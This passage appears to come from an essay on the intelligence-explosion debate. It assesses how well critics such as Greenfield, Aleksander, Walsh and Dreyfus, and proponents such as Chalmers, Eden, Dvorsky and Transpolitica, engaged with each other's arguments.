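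The last ground, which McDermott and Dennett gave, is that other topics are more urgent. This is a good reason for an individual to spend her time on something else, but it isn't evidence about whether the singularity will happen. A dentist never needs to form an opinion about superintelligence, but a minister in charge of AI policy can't call the subject less urgent without some estimate of when superintelligence might arrive, and he has to look at the arguments to get one. Some economists simply limit their forecasts. Daron Acemoglu estimated the effects of AI over no more than ten years, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the lack of a longer forecast as a prediction about later years.

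### How many critics answered the arguments

In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 articles in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He judged about four to be wholeheartedly in favour of the singularity, eleven or so sympathetic, three mildly sceptical and seven wholeheartedly sceptical. Three of the seven, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, addressed his arguments in detail, but in his view the other four expressed their scepticism without really engaging.

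The four did give reasons, though. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought AI would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thought it would lack a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought it would lack a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could give a machine a robotic body and a society of other machines. He added that if intelligence means understanding, his argument works just as well for machines that understand more than people do.

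The AI researcher Igor Aleksander held that designing a machine more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of the mind. Chalmers replied that engineers might copy a brain without understanding it, or use machine learning to reach intelligence in a different way. Later progress in AI supports Chalmers. Companies train systems that do much intellectual work better than most people, and nobody has a complete theory of how either the systems or human minds work.

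Chalmers was judging replies to his own paper, so he may have been strict about what counted as engagement. But people who think the singularity isn't worth discussing rarely write an article about it, so probably fewer than three in seven of all critics have looked at the arguments.

In 2008 and 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an American society of AI researchers, considered the long-term future of the field. Its chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported that the members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control over machines. The members still wanted more research on how to keep complex systems from behaving unexpectedly, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. Someone with no time to study the question could reasonably have deferred to the panel in 2009. But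 the short published report gave little of the panel's reasoning, so readers could not tell whether the members had found a fault in Good's argument or just thought it far-fetched.

In April 2000, Hofstadter organised a symposium at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The speakers included Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to overtake people, and Bill Joy, a computer scientist alarmed by the prospect. Hofstadter disliked much of what he had read by Kurzweil and Moravec, but he could not easily say what was wrong with it, and he thought scientists should stop laughing at it and find out. Chalmers first thought about an intelligence explosion while he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory in the early 1990s.

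For years Hofstadter believed that machines with human-level minds were probably centuries away. In a 2023 interview he said that progress in AI, particularly recent language models, had shaken some of his deepest beliefs, and that he now feared AI would soon leave people far behind. His testimony has some value because he had resisted this conclusion for decades and found it horrifying, so neither habit nor wishful thinking explains it. But he was reacting to what the systems could do, which anyone can examine directly, so his change of mind adds little further evidence.

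Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who ran a small think tank in London, tried to bring the two sides together. He and his colleagues held conference sessions on the singularity in 2009 and 2010, and found it hard to tell which claims the critics were attacking, because proponents disagreed about the causes, the timescale and even whether machines or enhanced people would become superintelligent. They then invited nearly everyone who had studied the subject to write for a book, and printed a short rebuttal from a known critic after each essay. Vinge answered the charge of faith in this book.

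In his 2016 report, Eden wrote that critics of AI risk were unusual in that they "delegitimise" the debate. One American think tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden concluded that the debate had barely begun. He showed that some critics were attacking a caricature, but he went too far in suggesting that experts hardly disagreed about whether the subject mattered. None of the speakers at his sessions thought that people should ignore the risks of AI, but researchers who did think so had little reason to attend.

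Eden did praise one critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, who specified which claim he rejected. Chaisson measures how much energy flows through each gram of a system every second, and finds that it rises from galaxies to living things to machines. He accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come. He denies only that its arrival would be a break in history, because he sees no reason to think it more important on a cosmic scale than earlier steps of the same kind. A proponent can agree with him about the cosmic scale and still think the step would matter enormously to the people alive at the time.

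Another exchange began in the same year. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, collected several arguments that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a reply in 2017. Walsh asked, for example, why self-improvement should take off at around the human level, as if that level were special. A fair answer is that people design today's machines, so the human level is roughly where machines could take over the design work. That doesn't show that the work would then speed up, and Chalmers also accepts Walsh's conclusion that an explosion is not inevitable.

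By 2025 outsiders were studying the dispute itself. The political scientists Fisher and Severini divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to match human intelligence and transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make different long-range forecasts, while strong ones think such forecasts are worthless or a distraction.

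Fisher and Severini argue that the camps' underlying disagreement is about three things: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovation will outrun the obstacles to it. Fisher and Severini think transformationalists have a heavy burden of argument because they need a favourable answer to all three. The pair also partly blame universities, where historians and social scientists often dismissed questions about the long-term course of technology, especially when the questions came from the technology industry. The debate then continued without academic review, and scholars could complain that it lacked rigour.

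This criticism of universities seems fair, but Fisher and Severini are wrong to put all three questions beyond scientific proof. The third is close to the question of whether the returns to AI research are high enough for progress to accelerate. Economists are already trying to measure those returns, and evidence can settle the third question, though it may be hard to do.

The singularity has a claim to a hearing because its proponents have published arguments with identifiable premises, informed critics have found some faults and missed others, and people can now test part of the idea. None of this was true in 1951. Giving the idea a hearing falls far short of believing it, and some of the people who examined Chalmers's argument most closely were among its firmest opponents.

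### Proponents who dismiss critics

Some proponents refuse to argue in the same ways. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* begins by complaining, reasonably, that critics use the hype and overconfidence of some enthusiasts as a reason to ignore the whole idea. It then attributes the critics' doubts to a fear of death, a fear that machines will make humanity unimportant, and a half-conscious hope that people have souls. It also calls four of their arguments flawed, including the claim that AI is like any other technology, but it gives far more space to the critics' psychology than to the flaws.

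Proudfoot uses the fear of death to explain why people believe in the singularity, and Transpolitica uses it to explain why others don't. If the same fear can produce both opinions, knowing that someone is afraid of death does not help us decide whether they are right.

Name-calling has the same fault. Sofge's article annoyed the futurist George Dvorsky, who challenged Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist whom Sofge had quoted. In their debate, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the two disagreed about how quickly machines could improve themselves. Dvorsky complained that the bad reputation of the word "singularity" had made "Singularity-denialism" fashionable. "Denialism" suggests rejecting an established fact, as Holocaust deniers do, but nobody had established that the singularity would happen.

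Naam was not denying much. He was certain that machines more intelligent than people are possible in principle, but he expected slow progress, partly because many important problems need exponentially more computation for each step forward. He had also told Sofge that AI was heading only towards better specialised systems, not general intelligence. That opinion has not lasted, since a single model can now hold a conversation, write a program and prove a theorem. But he had offered an argument that later evidence could count against, so "denialist" was a poor description of him. By the end he and Dvorsky agreed that people should replace the word "singularity" with something more specific.

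Even Eden, who wanted a better-informed debate, ended his report by hoping that people would not leave the subject to "pundits, amateurs, and opinionated philistines".

AI researchers had treated one of their own critics badly long before this. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a report for the RAND Corporation, that the methods of the time would not lead to human-level intelligence. He was an outsider who drew on continental philosophy and was often careless with terms, and some later historians thought that AI researchers had been right to ignore him. Muehlhauser expected to agree with those historians, but after reading the report he thought Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. The researchers had hardly answered Dreyfus, and when they did, they often misrepresented his arguments.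 Muehlhauser admits that he might not have read the report either if he had been working at the time, because a philosopher's attack on prestigious computer scientists would not have sounded promising.
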